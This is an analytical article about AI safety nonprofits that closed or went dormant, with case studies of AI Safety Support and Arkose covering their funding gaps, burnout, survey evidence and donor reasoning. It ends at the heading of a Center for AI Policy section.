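# Shutdowns and wind-downs of AI safety organizations founded since 2021

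## How young AI safety organizations end, and how complete the record is

AI safety organizations try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from misuse by criminals or states to a loss of human control over the systems. A few are relatively old, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, founded in 2000, but most are much younger. Dozens have started since 2021, as language models improved and philanthropic funding for the field grew, and some of these have already closed, gone quiet or passed their work to others.

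AI safety research groups run experiments on AI models or develop theory about how to control them. Policy advocates draft proposals and meet legislators. Field-building organizations bring people into the field and support them through courses, fellowships, career advice and shared offices. A smaller group of organizations builds tools for the others, such as forecasting software and public directories. Many organizations do more than one of these things, and a single program may end while the organization continues.

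Nearly all of these organizations are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one researcher's census of the field, counts the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in total, up from 400 in the same researcher's estimate for 2022. It lists 53 technical groups that started in 2021 or later. Of these, 32 have five or fewer full-time staff, and a handful consist of one person. The smallest groups may have almost no reserves. Nik Samoylov founded the Campaign for AI Safety, which called for a moratorium on advancing AI capabilities. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Samoylov told supporters that the campaign's account held $2,073.24, less than the cost of a week's work.

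### Legal forms and funders

In the United States the usual legal form is the 501(c)(3), a nonprofit that can receive tax-deductible donations but may do only limited lobbying. A group that wants to lobby freely can set up a 501(c)(4) instead, but donations to it are not deductible. Many new projects have no legal entity of their own and use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity such as Ashgro that holds their money and handles their legal duties. Some later leave their sponsor. For example, the head of the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong announced on Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page a new 501(c)(3) to replace sponsorship by the Center for Applied Rationality. Other groups are part of a university or a larger nonprofit. A minority are companies, including public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a social purpose alongside profit.

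Legal form affects how visible an ending is. An independent American nonprofit of any size files an annual return that outsiders can read. A sponsored project's income and spending go into its sponsor's return, so the project can stop without leaving a public trace. A program inside a university department can also end this way.

Few funders support AI safety work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose figures are often best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the largest, with 226 public grants worth about $400 million for AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes the giving of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants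 worth about $35 million in the same year. The average grant was roughly $1.8 million from Coefficient Giving and $0.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though a few very large grants may raise both averages.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller, at around $3 million a year by the bulletin's estimate. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity at the center of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. New projects still relied on it because it specialized in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and beginners. It also made grants that other charities find awkward. One of its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy were legally complex, and that many took disproportionate time. The managers announced in 2026 that they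 would close it.

The FTX Future Fund, briefly another large source of grants, collapsed in November 2022 together with the cryptocurrency exchange that had paid for it.

For an organization of five people, one grant can cover most of the budget, and a refusal leaves few other funders to ask. Yet total funding for AI safety has been rising fast. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. It also forecasts that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will go from $60 million to $350 million, although the $350 million comes from doubling the growth of the first half of the year. The LTFF's successor opened with a seed grant of about $1 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the fund's bet that the field "doesn't have enough organizations" to use the money on its way. An organization that closed for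 lack of funds in 2025 or 2026 therefore did so while the field's funding was growing. The cause was either the funding bar, which is the expected value a funder requires before making a grant, or funders' view of that particular project.

### The ways an organization can end

The simplest ending is closure, in which the organization stops its work, pays its debts and dissolves its legal entity. A wind-down is the planned process that leads to closure.

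A dormant organization still exists as an entity but has stopped active work. Founders prefer to call this a pause, hibernation or maintenance mode. One example is the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a maker of forecasting and estimation tools that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019. It will keep two of its programs, Guesstimate and SquiggleHub, running but will do no new research or development (Gooen, 2026, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*).

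In a merger, two organizations combine their staff under one board, and at least one of the two names usually disappears. In a handover, one organization transfers only a program, fund or asset to another that continues it. The first organization may then close or turn to something else. Absorption by a parent happens to projects that were never independent. The host organization moves the project's staff and tasks into its other work, or dissolves the project.

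Real cases mix these forms. Ought was a 501(c)(3) that did research on delegating reasoning to AI. In September 2023 it spun off Elicit, its AI assistant for researchers, as a public benefit corporation, sold the new company its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor who mapped the field for the training program MATS compared this to OpenAI's move from nonprofit to company and wondered how Ought's donors felt. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund and is a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that the donors were probably pleased. By Chen's reading of the tax returns, Ought spent about $10 million over its life as a nonprofit and now has $8 million in cash from the sale of its Elicit shares, which an independent board can spend on its mission. Whether Ought ended depends on whether one means the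 research team, which has gone, the product, which belongs to a company that investors valued at $100 million in early 2025, or the charity, which survives as a donor to other projects.

The table below lists endings for which both a start and an end can be dated. The LTFF and the Future of Humanity Institute began well before 2021 and are included for comparison. The reasons for Arkose and the LTFF come from their own leaders, in *Arkose is Closing* and the LTFF's closing announcement. The dates for the two university groups come from the 2025 census.

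| Organization | Started | Ended | Form of ending | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (research) | 2005 | 2024 | Closure inside a university | Administrative obstacles within its faculty |
| Long-Term Future Fund (grants) | 2017 | Announced 2026 | Closure, with part of the balance going to a successor fund | Managers chose to step back; other opportunities; legal and institutional friction |
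| NYU Alignment Research Group (research) | 2022 | 2024 | Closure, according to the census | None given |
| Center for AI Policy (advocacy) | 2023 | 2025 | Closure | Loss of funding |
| Arkose (field-building) | By December 2023 | 2025 | Closure | No funding after applications to all the major funders of field-building |

AI Safety Support, a field-building group, closed when it ran out of money while the LTFF was still considering its application. The leaders of the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and of Alvea, a biotechnology company, chose to shut them down.

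### The AISafety.com map and its graveyard

The nearest thing to a public register of the field is a map on AISafety.com, which volunteers launched in 2023 and later redesigned. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of the redesign, describes sixteen categories, including advocacy and video, and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which the makers thought were worth keeping in view. The map depends partly on its readers, because the makers asked them to report anything that should be added, removed or changed.

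The graveyard contains little information about how projects ended. The announcement gave no count of the projects in the graveyard. The searchable list that accompanies the map had a little over 300 entries on 25 March 2026. Each entry has a name, a description and a category, but no founding date and no field for when or why a project stopped.

Several other entries were also out of date on that date. Coordinal Research, which built tools to automate alignment research, had an ordinary entry in the present tense, although its founder had already decided to stop unless new funding came. The map listed the NYU Alignment Research Group as a working team two years after the closure date in the census, and it still described Ought as a research lab. The map's editors do sometimes catch such changes. They had moved AI Safety Support to the "resource" category and accurately described it as mainly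 the home of a list of links, but a newcomer would not learn from this that an organization had failed.

Bryce Robertson, who helps run the site, wrote that lists of this sort "generally become outdated over time". Until then, the team had updated its databases as it happened to hear of changes. Robertson set out a schedule under which the team would check the databases about every three months and, for some of them, ask the owners of active projects for an update every six months. The team should eventually notice a dead website this way, but it is more likely to miss a founder who has stopped work but keeps the site up, or who does not answer the email.

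The record can also miss active organizations. A reader of *Map of AI Safety v2* asked whether its makers had deliberately left out Tarbell, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI. The omission was not deliberate. Tarbell was in their separate directory of funders, and they added it to the map after the reader asked.

Such slips make it risky to infer a closure from a missing entry. The March 2026 list omits the Campaign for AI Safety, the grassroots advocacy nonprofit StakeOut.AI, the startup Encultured AI and the field-building group AI Safety Hub. It includes Conjecture, a London company, but not Refine, Conjecture's former program for new alignment researchers. Any of the missing groups may have closed, changed its name, joined another group or been overlooked by the editors. Samoylov's weekly updates show the Campaign for AI Safety putting up billboards in San Francisco and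 testing slogans on the public, but not what happened to it later. Orthogonal, a theoretical research group, and AI Lab Watch, which tracked the safety practices of AI companies, both still had ordinary entries in March 2026, and the 2025 census lists each with one full-time worker. An outsider can hardly tell whether a one-person organization has paused or ended. None of these seven belongs in a table of confirmed endings without a dated notice from someone who was there.

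### Why nobody can compute a closure rate

Calculating a closure rate requires knowing how many organizations started in a given period and how many of those later closed, and neither count is reliable.

The recorded number of organizations that stopped is too low because most endings go unannounced. A founder who writes a postmortem, an account of why a project ended and what its staff learned, does so after the money has run out and often while looking for a new job. Those who do write one tend to post it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where their friends and former funders will read it. Groups outside that circle, such as those in academia or China, have less reason to explain themselves there. Many projects also never became organizations. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor, describes a great many websites with a mission statement, a call for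 action and nothing after it. Its example is Legal Safety Lab, though the contractor had heard that the group might be working quietly. A strict count would exclude such sites, and including them would mean that a large share of the field ended within days of starting.

Sources differ on how many AI safety organizations have started. Dickens identified 77 in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The 2025 census has 119, of which 70 are technical and 49 work on policy, advocacy or similar areas, though its second table has only 45 rows. *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs*, a set of flashcards based on an earlier version of the AISafety.com map, covers 167 organizations, projects and programs. The map had passed 300 entries by March 2026, but that figure includes blogs, podcasts, newsletters and individual researchers.

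Of these, the census comes closest to providing a usable denominator, because it gives a founding year for every entry and, for the technical groups, a year of closure. It marks MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the NYU group as closed. MIRI moved from technical research to policy and public outreach rather than shutting down, so the census lists it as ending in 2024 in one table and starting that year in the other. Of the three, only the NYU group was founded in 2021 or later, which makes one closure among the 53 technical groups founded in that period, or about 2 percent.

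That figure is very unreliable. It covers organizations found through an AI search tool in 2025 and then checked on their websites, a method that favors survivors and misses groups whose sites had gone offline. The technical table includes field-building groups such as MATS but omits Arkose and AI Safety Support. Adding Arkose and AI Safety Support would bring the count to three closures among 55 organizations, or more than 5 percent. The table for policy and advocacy groups has no closure column and omits the Center for AI Policy. Also, 20 of the 53 groups started in 2024 or 2025, so they had little time to use up their first grant and close.

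Readers disputed the staff numbers too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had 18 technical staff, while the census listed 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI.

The census's growth figures don't show how many organizations closed, because they are net of closures. The number of active technical organizations grew by 24 percent a year and the number of non-technical ones by about 30 percent. A field that grows by 24 percent, from 50 organizations to 62, could have gained 12 and lost none, or gained 22 and lost 10. One commenter thought growth in technical organizations was already slowing in 2025. The author answered that the data stopped in September, before the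 year's last foundings.

The MATS project of spring 2026 set out to list every organization in the field, with its headcount and yearly spending, just before that year's new funding arrived. Its boundaries were also hard to draw. The same funder held senior roles at four companies, which creates a risk of double counting, and the youth program Non-Trivial spends between 10 and 25 percent of its effort on AI. MATS planned to publish the results in a formal report. The census could be used to calculate a real closure rate if someone checked after two or three years what had happened to every organization on the list, including those that no longer responded.

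## AI Safety Support: burnout while a grant application went undecided

AI Safety Support (AISS) helped people who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way into the field. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn started it in Australia in 2020, slightly before the wave of organizations that began in 2021. *Announcing AI Safety Support* (Linsefors, 2020) dates its web page to May 2020 and its legal incorporation to October. By then both founders had spent most of their working time on it for months.

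Their longest-running program was an online Discussion Day, held twice a month at different hours so that people in Asia, Europe and the Americas could each attend at least one. Someone gave a talk on research in progress, and the participants then split into small groups. The founders also paired newcomers with mentors. A third-year PhD student could be a mentor, because the field was so new that they already counted as senior. AISS helped grow the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created. The group later added a newsletter, free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety, and fiscal sponsorship. The founders did not ask people to prove their worth before helping them. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile that draws on Australian charity filings, gives their principle as "helping instead of vetting".

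AISS mostly helped students who could not pay, so it depended on donors. The founding post asked for donations and mentioned that one fairly large gift was late, with no new date. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, the group had received $425,000 by July 2022: $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF. The Future Fund, the source of almost half of that money, collapsed four months later.

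### The announcement and the replies

On 30 July 2023, Hepburn announced an "indefinite pause" for AISS in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. Hepburn kept the post to a few paragraphs, expecting never to write a fuller explanation. AISS had already been paused for a while, and someone else might reopen it one day. Lack of funding was only one factor in the decision, and Hepburn was not looking for offers of money.

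Readers asked about the other factors, and one asked whether Hepburn had burnt out or run out of funds. Hepburn said both. AISS had used up its money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. Hepburn wrote that by then even full funding would not have changed the outcome for long: "I would not want to be running it when we next needed funding." Another reader suggested applying to Manifund and was told that funding would no longer help.

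Another commenter said that, as far as they knew, the closure was "100%" due to lack of funding, and added that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Both accounts begin with the missing grant, but the commenter's implies that timely money would have saved AISS, while Hepburn's implies that it would have paid for one more funding period, after which the group would have needed a new leader. Hepburn's account is more reliable on this point because it concerns what Hepburn was willing to do. But Hepburn's unwillingness had grown during the wait, and the founder might have had more energy left if a grant had come promptly.

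Hepburn's burnout seems to have come more from raising money than from the work itself. Hepburn could not face the next round of applications. In a comment under Caleb Parikh's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Hepburn wrote that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down. EA Funds, which Parikh led, apologized for the bad experience and invited private feedback. Burnout and lack of funds therefore should not count as independent causes in this case. The work stopped when the money ran out, and exhaustion explains why Hepburn did not restart it.

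### A donor waits for the fund

Hepburn mainly asked funders for better communication, which would have helped "independent of how long it takes to process a decision". Hepburn made this request because of a conversation, a few weeks before the announcement, with someone who could have funded AISS for a full year.

This donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had enough money and concluded that its managers must have a concern about AISS that outsiders could not see. Hepburn did not know the state of the fund's finances either, so could not correct the mistake. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the fund had not decided because it was low on money. Hepburn wrote that if AISS had fallen below the normal funding bar, the fund would already have rejected it. If Hepburn had known this earlier and told the donor, the donor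 might have helped AISS, the fund or both.

Only Hepburn has described the conversation with the donor, who remains anonymous, but the fund's shortage of money is much better documented. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its recent grants, put its reserves at $992,870.53 on 3 July 2023. The fund had spent about $1 million a month that spring, so it had roughly one month's money left around the time Hepburn was talking to the donor. Its managers had put on hold about the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met their standard for funding.

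They were also overloaded. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, admitted that the fund had not stayed "fast and reliable" as it grew. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023.

Parikh's update came out on 2 August, three days after Hepburn's post. Parikh forecast that the LTFF would receive $120,000 a month from donors, which a matching offer from Open Philanthropy would raise to $360,000. The fund's managers wanted to give out $1 million a month. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months, and Parikh expected to reject applications that the managers thought promising. The report that gives the July reserves mentions the same matching offer, so it was probably not published much before the update, and an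 outsider in early July had little chance of knowing how little money the fund had left.

The worst of the shortage passed quickly. Parikh and Zhang's appeal to donors (2023) described it as unexpectedly large, and in it one manager, Oliver Habryka, wrote that good grants were "blocked on lack of funding". By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linchuan Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, though it could still spend only about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what it wanted. Hepburn had announced AISS's pause six weeks earlier. A small donation in July might have kept AISS running until its grant application was decided, though the application might still have been rejected.

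### What a donor can infer from silence

The donor's reasoning was sensible given the belief that the fund had money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks a project has a 60 percent chance of being good. Out of 100 such projects, 60 are good and 40 are doubtful. The donor expects the fund to stay silent on 20 percent of the good ones (12 projects) and 60 percent of the doubtful ones (24 projects). Of the 36 projects that hear nothing, 12 are good, so silence lowers the donor's estimate from 60 to 33 percent, and a careful donor may well keep the money.

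If the fund is silent only because it is short of money, and this delays good and doubtful projects equally often, the donor learns nothing about quality from the silence and the estimate stays at 60 percent. Suppose instead that the fund rejects most doubtful projects at once and keeps good ones waiting until money arrives, so that 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of doubtful ones are waiting. A project without an answer is then more likely to be good than the donor first thought.

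| What the donor believes about the fund | Good projects without an answer (of 60) | Doubtful projects without an answer (of 40) | Chance that a project without an answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has money and hesitates over doubtful projects | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| It is short of money, which delays half of each group | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| It rejects weak projects at once and lacks money for the rest | 48 | 8 | 86% |

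Hepburn's account matches the last row, but the fund's practice did not fit it exactly. The fund held the weaker grants among those that met its standard. From January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted about 37 percent of all applications. If that rate had continued, out of every 100 applications the fund would have rejected 63, funded 22 and held 15. A project on hold would have ranked above most applicants and below those funded immediately. A donor with a year's funding to give would have found that ranking useful to know, and it is very different from the hidden concern that this donor imagined.

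Some silence also came from slowness. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) put the fund's typical response time at about a month and the average at about two, and called this "obviously very bad". The delays were partly due to managers holding applications that were above their old bar but below the current one, while they waited for money or tried to refer them elsewhere. An applicant who had heard nothing could not tell whether their application was being held or was stuck in a backlog. One participant who had raised money for other nonprofits guessed that two months was still faster than 80 percent of foundations. Hepburn never stated how long AISS had waited, so its wait cannot be compared with these figures.

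The harm can also spread from one donor to the next. A second donor who hears that the first declined may treat this as new evidence against the project and decline too, even though both refusals stem from the same unanswered application. Economists call this an information cascade. In its appeal to donors, the fund mentioned its awareness of such cascades as a strength, but it seems to have helped start one in this case.

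Funders do rely on each other's judgment to some degree. During the question session, one LTFF manager denied giving much weight to Open Philanthropy's evaluations but listed exceptions, such as reputational risks. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy warned in the same thread against inferring much from a lack of Open Philanthropy funding, because its staff were so short of time. Another participant proposed a public list of the projects that the LTFF would have funded with more money, ideally with the managers' scores. Such an endorsement from the fund could have persuaded AISS's hesitant donor. The fund would have needed applicants' consent, and some would surely have refused, since 52 grantees in its 2023 report had asked it not to publish anything about their grants. A private email to each applicant on hold would have been easier and would still have given Hepburn something to show the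 donor.

### What continued after the pause

AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity, did not close. Hepburn promised in the announcement that it would keep supporting several other projects, which by then were much larger than the founders' own program. CivicGraph lists the charity's revenue as $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. The charity passed most of this money on, and CivicGraph puts its annual giving at $4.7 million.

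AISS could therefore run out of money inside a charity that handled millions, because the millions were for other people's work and a fiscal sponsor cannot spend such grants on its own newsletter or health coaching. The best-documented example is MATS, the training program for new researchers. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) records $1,538,000 for the program's third cohort, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,240,840 for the fourth.

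The grants continued after the pause. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $732,631 from November 2023 and $2,381,609 from May 2024, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) adds $709,567 from October 2024. AI Safety Support would have looked like a thriving organization to anyone who searched for it in a grants database that year. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was making grants for the MATS program to a separate organization, MATS Research.

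The Slack survived too. According to a reply in the comments, moderating it was not much of a burden, though ideally somebody else would take ownership. AISafety.com's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, now lists it as the largest real-time community in the field, with thousands of members. Linsefors also maintained the group's collection of resources, *lots of links*, until at least December 2024.

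Hepburn's next project was Ashgro, which focused entirely on fiscal sponsorship, previously one part of AISS's work. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* lists the public guide AI Safety Info among its clients. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, which gives it a regular income that AISS's free services never had, although it still depends on its clients winning grants.

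For newcomers, the nearest replacement was AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that one commenter credited with taking on several of AISS's main duties in a "distributed, scalable, grassroots" form. *In-person AI safety communities*, another AISafety.com page, lists it as active on Discord, where it helps people navigate the field and choose projects that suit their skills. It did not replace everything, and one commenter who had discussed with AISS a plan to sponsor UK work visas within a year or two was now less sure about moving there.

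## Arkose: closed for lack of funding despite favorable survey results

Unlike AI Safety Support, which mostly helped students who came looking for advice, Arkose approached professors, research engineers and other machine learning professionals who had not asked for any. Many of them had never thought about working on AI safety. Arkose usually offered each person a single call. Its staff hoped that people with a publication record could contribute to safety research quickly and lead others in it.

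### How the calls worked

Arkose listed researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, and chose those it thought would benefit most from a call. According to *Arkose is Closing*, the organization emailed 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3 percent responded. Other callers applied through the website or came from organizations such as MATS and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

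Calls lasted 37 minutes on average. The adviser explained why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, discussed safety research close to the person's own field, and suggested jobs, grants or one of 41 experts who had agreed to talk to newcomers. Arkose said that "career coaching" was often the wrong way to present the calls, especially to academics, and that it was more useful to tell them that safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and money for research. Only 4 percent of people had a second or third call, though 114 set goals and had Arkose check on their progress.

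Arkose valued the cold emails for their counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened anyway. People referred by MATS already had a way into the field, but by Arkose's assessment, 46 percent of the people it reached by email knew nothing about AI safety before the call, and another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments.

### Origin, staff and money

Before founding Arkose, Vael Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from AI in early 2022. That July, Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, funded largely by the FTX Future Fund, to continue this outreach and mentor new field-builders. The hub closed about six months later as the FTX money ran out. Gates had not enjoyed the mentoring and planned a narrower successor, probably to be called Arkose.

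Arkose started with one large grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose, payable through a charity called Players Philanthropy Fund. The round's six advisers used a procedure that favors projects at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone likes, so the grant does not show that most of them rated Arkose highly.

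Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* describes a team of three: Gates, who made the calls, and two colleagues in operations. In 2024 Gates moved to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, but remained an adviser to Arkose. Victoria Brook, who had worked for AI Safety Quest and other small field-building groups, became executive director and ran Arkose from Edinburgh. By October Arkose was short of secure funding. Its *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)* (2024) offered a three-month initial contract and stated that the organization was still seeking funding for 2025.

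In a funding request posted after 223 calls, Arkose put its costs at about $25,000 a month. It expected the $683,000 to last until May or June 2025, and the only other grant it listed from the previous year was $10,000 from the same fund. It asked for $300,000 to run for another year and make at least 300 calls, or about $1,000 per call. Its past rate was lower, at 311 calls in about a year and a half, or nearly $1,500 per call at $25,000 a month, although the money also paid for the website and its lists of papers, jobs and researchers.

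### What the survey can support

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 professionals, 179 of them found through direct email. In the summary of its closing post, Arkose reported that 78 percent "of those professionals" said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. According to a footnote, this figure is based on the 52 percent who gave feedback.

About 162 of the 311 people Arkose called (52 percent) gave feedback, and about 126 of those (78 percent) answered positively. That is 41 percent of everyone called. Answers from the 149 who gave no feedback could have changed the result for the whole group.

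| Assumption about the 149 people who gave no feedback | Positive answers in total (of 311) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None would have been positive | 126 | 41% |
| Half as likely to be positive as those who answered | 184 | 59% |
| As likely to be positive as those who answered | 242 | 78% |
| All would have been positive | 275 | 88% |

The true share could be from 41 to 88 percent. It is probably below 78 percent, because people who found a call useless have less reason to fill in a form about it, though people also ignore forms because they are busy. But the result was similar in the funding request, where 79 percent of respondents were positive after a call with Gates and 76 percent after a call with Brook, though only 38 people had answered about Brook.

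Even if everyone had answered, the survey would have measured people's expectations more than changes in their work. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, written after 161 calls, explains that the form asked people how much they thought the call *would* change their involvement. They answered right after talking to someone who wanted to help them, so some may have been polite. Most also expected a small effect. Of the 86 people who had answered by then, 53 expected the call to speed them up by no more than three months, 12 expected three to twelve months, and 3 reported a significant change of direction. Arkose thought even one to three months was a great outcome for some people, such as professors.

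People often fail to act on their intentions. In experiments discussed in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, medium-to-large changes in people's intentions led to only small-to-medium changes in behavior. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which about half of the people who meant to adopt a healthier behavior failed to do so. A researcher who wants to change fields may also need a new grant, new collaborators and an employer's consent.

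### Whether Arkose tracked careers

To find out what people did next, Arkose sent them a form six months after the call, but it had only 12 responses when it wrote the funding request. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These answers are encouraging, but they come from very few people, and those who had acted on the call were probably the most likely to reply. When a reader of the closing post asked about career changes and publications, Arkose shared a chart of the six-month answers and said privacy concerns made it hard to publicize individual successes.

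Gates had earlier followed up much more successfully with a similar group. Five to six months after the 2022 interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15 percent) had taken any new action in their work because of it. The interviews were mainly for research and offered much less practical help than Arkose's calls, so Arkose may well have done better. If only 15 percent of Arkose's calls led to new action, then at $1,500 per call it spent about $10,000 for each person who did something new. That would be a low price for getting someone to start an AI safety research group, but a high one for getting them to read a few more papers.

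A comparison group would have given stronger evidence, but a trial in another field shows how difficult such evidence is to get. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a randomized trial of one-to-one calls for people who wanted to help animals through their careers. Of 134 applicants, the charity invited 68 to a call and turned the rest away, then surveyed both groups six months after they had applied. It also checked LinkedIn for job changes, which did not require people to answer a survey. The charity thought the results were promising. But more people dropped out of the control group than the group offered calls, and when Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with other methods, none of the differences was statistically significant.

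It would be unfair to expect a team of two or three people to settle a question that this trial left open. But Arkose had one advantage, because most of its callers published their work. Somebody could have searched for safety papers by all 311 and reported only the total to protect their privacy. Without a comparison group, the total would not have proved that the calls caused anything, but it would have included papers by people who ignored the forms.

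### From the public appeal to the closure

After nearly 300 calls, Arkose announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it might have to close within weeks. It needed $200,000, which with its remaining money would pay for another year. One reader took the post's original title to mean that the decision was final, so Arkose changed it to *Arkose may be closing, but you can help*. Arkose also posted the appeal on Manifund after another reader recommended the site.

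Donors would get their money back unless the appeal reached its minimum. This protected them from paying for a few more weeks of an organization that was going to close anyway, but small gifts could help only if a large donor came forward. On Manifund, one person expressed interest in giving $8,000, or 4 percent of what Arkose needed, if the total came close. Arkose later added a note that it was no longer requesting funding, and then published its closing post.

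Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. According to the appeal, several had described it as just below their funding bar. The complaint in the closing post of "little to no feedback" is compatible with this, since a funder can tell an applicant that it narrowly missed without saying what to improve. A commenter regretted that funders did not explain more, and other closed organizations have made the same complaint.

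The field was not short of money at the time. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, puts the team's giving in 2025 at over $150 million. It also describes how the team had judged earlier programs. In 2020 and 2023, the team asked people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of respondents put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences. Like Arkose's evidence, these answers were self-reported, and the team found some respondents through the programs it was assessing. But most respondents had already entered the field, while Arkose's evidence came from people who might never enter it. Arkose began its calls in December 2023, too late to appear in either survey.

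### A guess about the funders' worry

A reader asked why funders had said no despite the favorable survey results. Arkose suggested that funders might be worried that a badly handled approach could make senior people lose interest in AI safety. It called this "just a guess" and expected that other factors mattered too.

No funder has confirmed the guess, but the worry is reasonable. The Coefficient Giving piece, which doesn't mention Arkose, lists alienating potential sympathizers among the ways field-building can do harm. Gates had also seen this happen in a pilot at the Field Building Hub, where 28 researchers worked through a five-hour survey with readings on AI safety. Two came out highly interested and two actively aggravated, a ratio Gates called "not great". A 37-minute conversation is much less of an imposition than a five-hour survey, and Arkose believed that people rarely found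 its calls unhelpful.

Arkose sent feedback forms only to people who had taken a call, so it had no way of knowing whether its emails made others think less of the field. At a response rate of 2.3 percent, 179 calls imply at least 7,800 emails, nearly all to people who never replied. Most of them probably deleted the message and forgot it.

Arkose had given two more possible reasons in its funding request, in a list of ways the project might fail. First, the pool of suitable people might be too small. The response rate to cold emails had fallen from 2.9 to 1.7 percent since Brook took over, partly because Arkose had contacted the most promising people first and partly because Brook's time zone made calls with Americans harder to arrange. A funder would be paying for future calls, which might go to less promising people than the calls in the survey. Second, the model might be below the funding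 bar "even when well executed", because it is hard to change a researcher's direction with a single call. This second reason fits what the funders told Arkose at least as well as the guess about senior people does.

### Reshaping the program or closing it

Arkose decided against trying to "massively change" its work to appeal to funders, although it had some ideas it could have developed. It had already tried contacting cybersecurity professionals, and had considered approaching astrophysicists, who are used to machine learning and very large datasets, running stalls at conferences, and adding a second adviser in the United States. It also had contacts, experts and a working website, which would be harder to rebuild later.

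But Arkose did not know what the funders objected to. Writing to astrophysicists would not help if the funders disliked cold emails, and adding a second adviser would not help if they doubted that one call could change a career. Arkose also had little time. If its costs were still $25,000 a month, its request for $200,000 to complete a year's budget implies that it had about $100,000 left, enough for four months. It had estimated that finding new funding would take at least three months, which would have left about one month to design and test a new program before asking the same funders again. Closing was therefore a sensible decision.

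Reshaping would have been more realistic in late 2024, when Arkose already knew it had no money for the second half of 2025. A few months spent testing in-person events, or following up the first 200 calls properly, might have given funders something new to consider. In its 2026 piece, published the year after Arkose closed, Coefficient Giving asked for programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. Arkose served much the same people, but remotely and from Scotland, and could not have known in 2024 what a funder would ask for two years later.

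Gates had reshaped the work once before, under easier conditions, when the Field Building Hub closed and Arkose replaced it. At that time Gates was financially secure, planned a break of two to five months while funders considered the new proposal, and made the changes mostly to suit Gates's own strengths.

Arkose expected its lists of papers, opportunities and researchers to stay online, with fewer updates. The team still thought the right people could make this kind of outreach work, and Brook offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try.

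## The Center for AI Policy: lost funding, hiring mistakes and a dispute over advocacy

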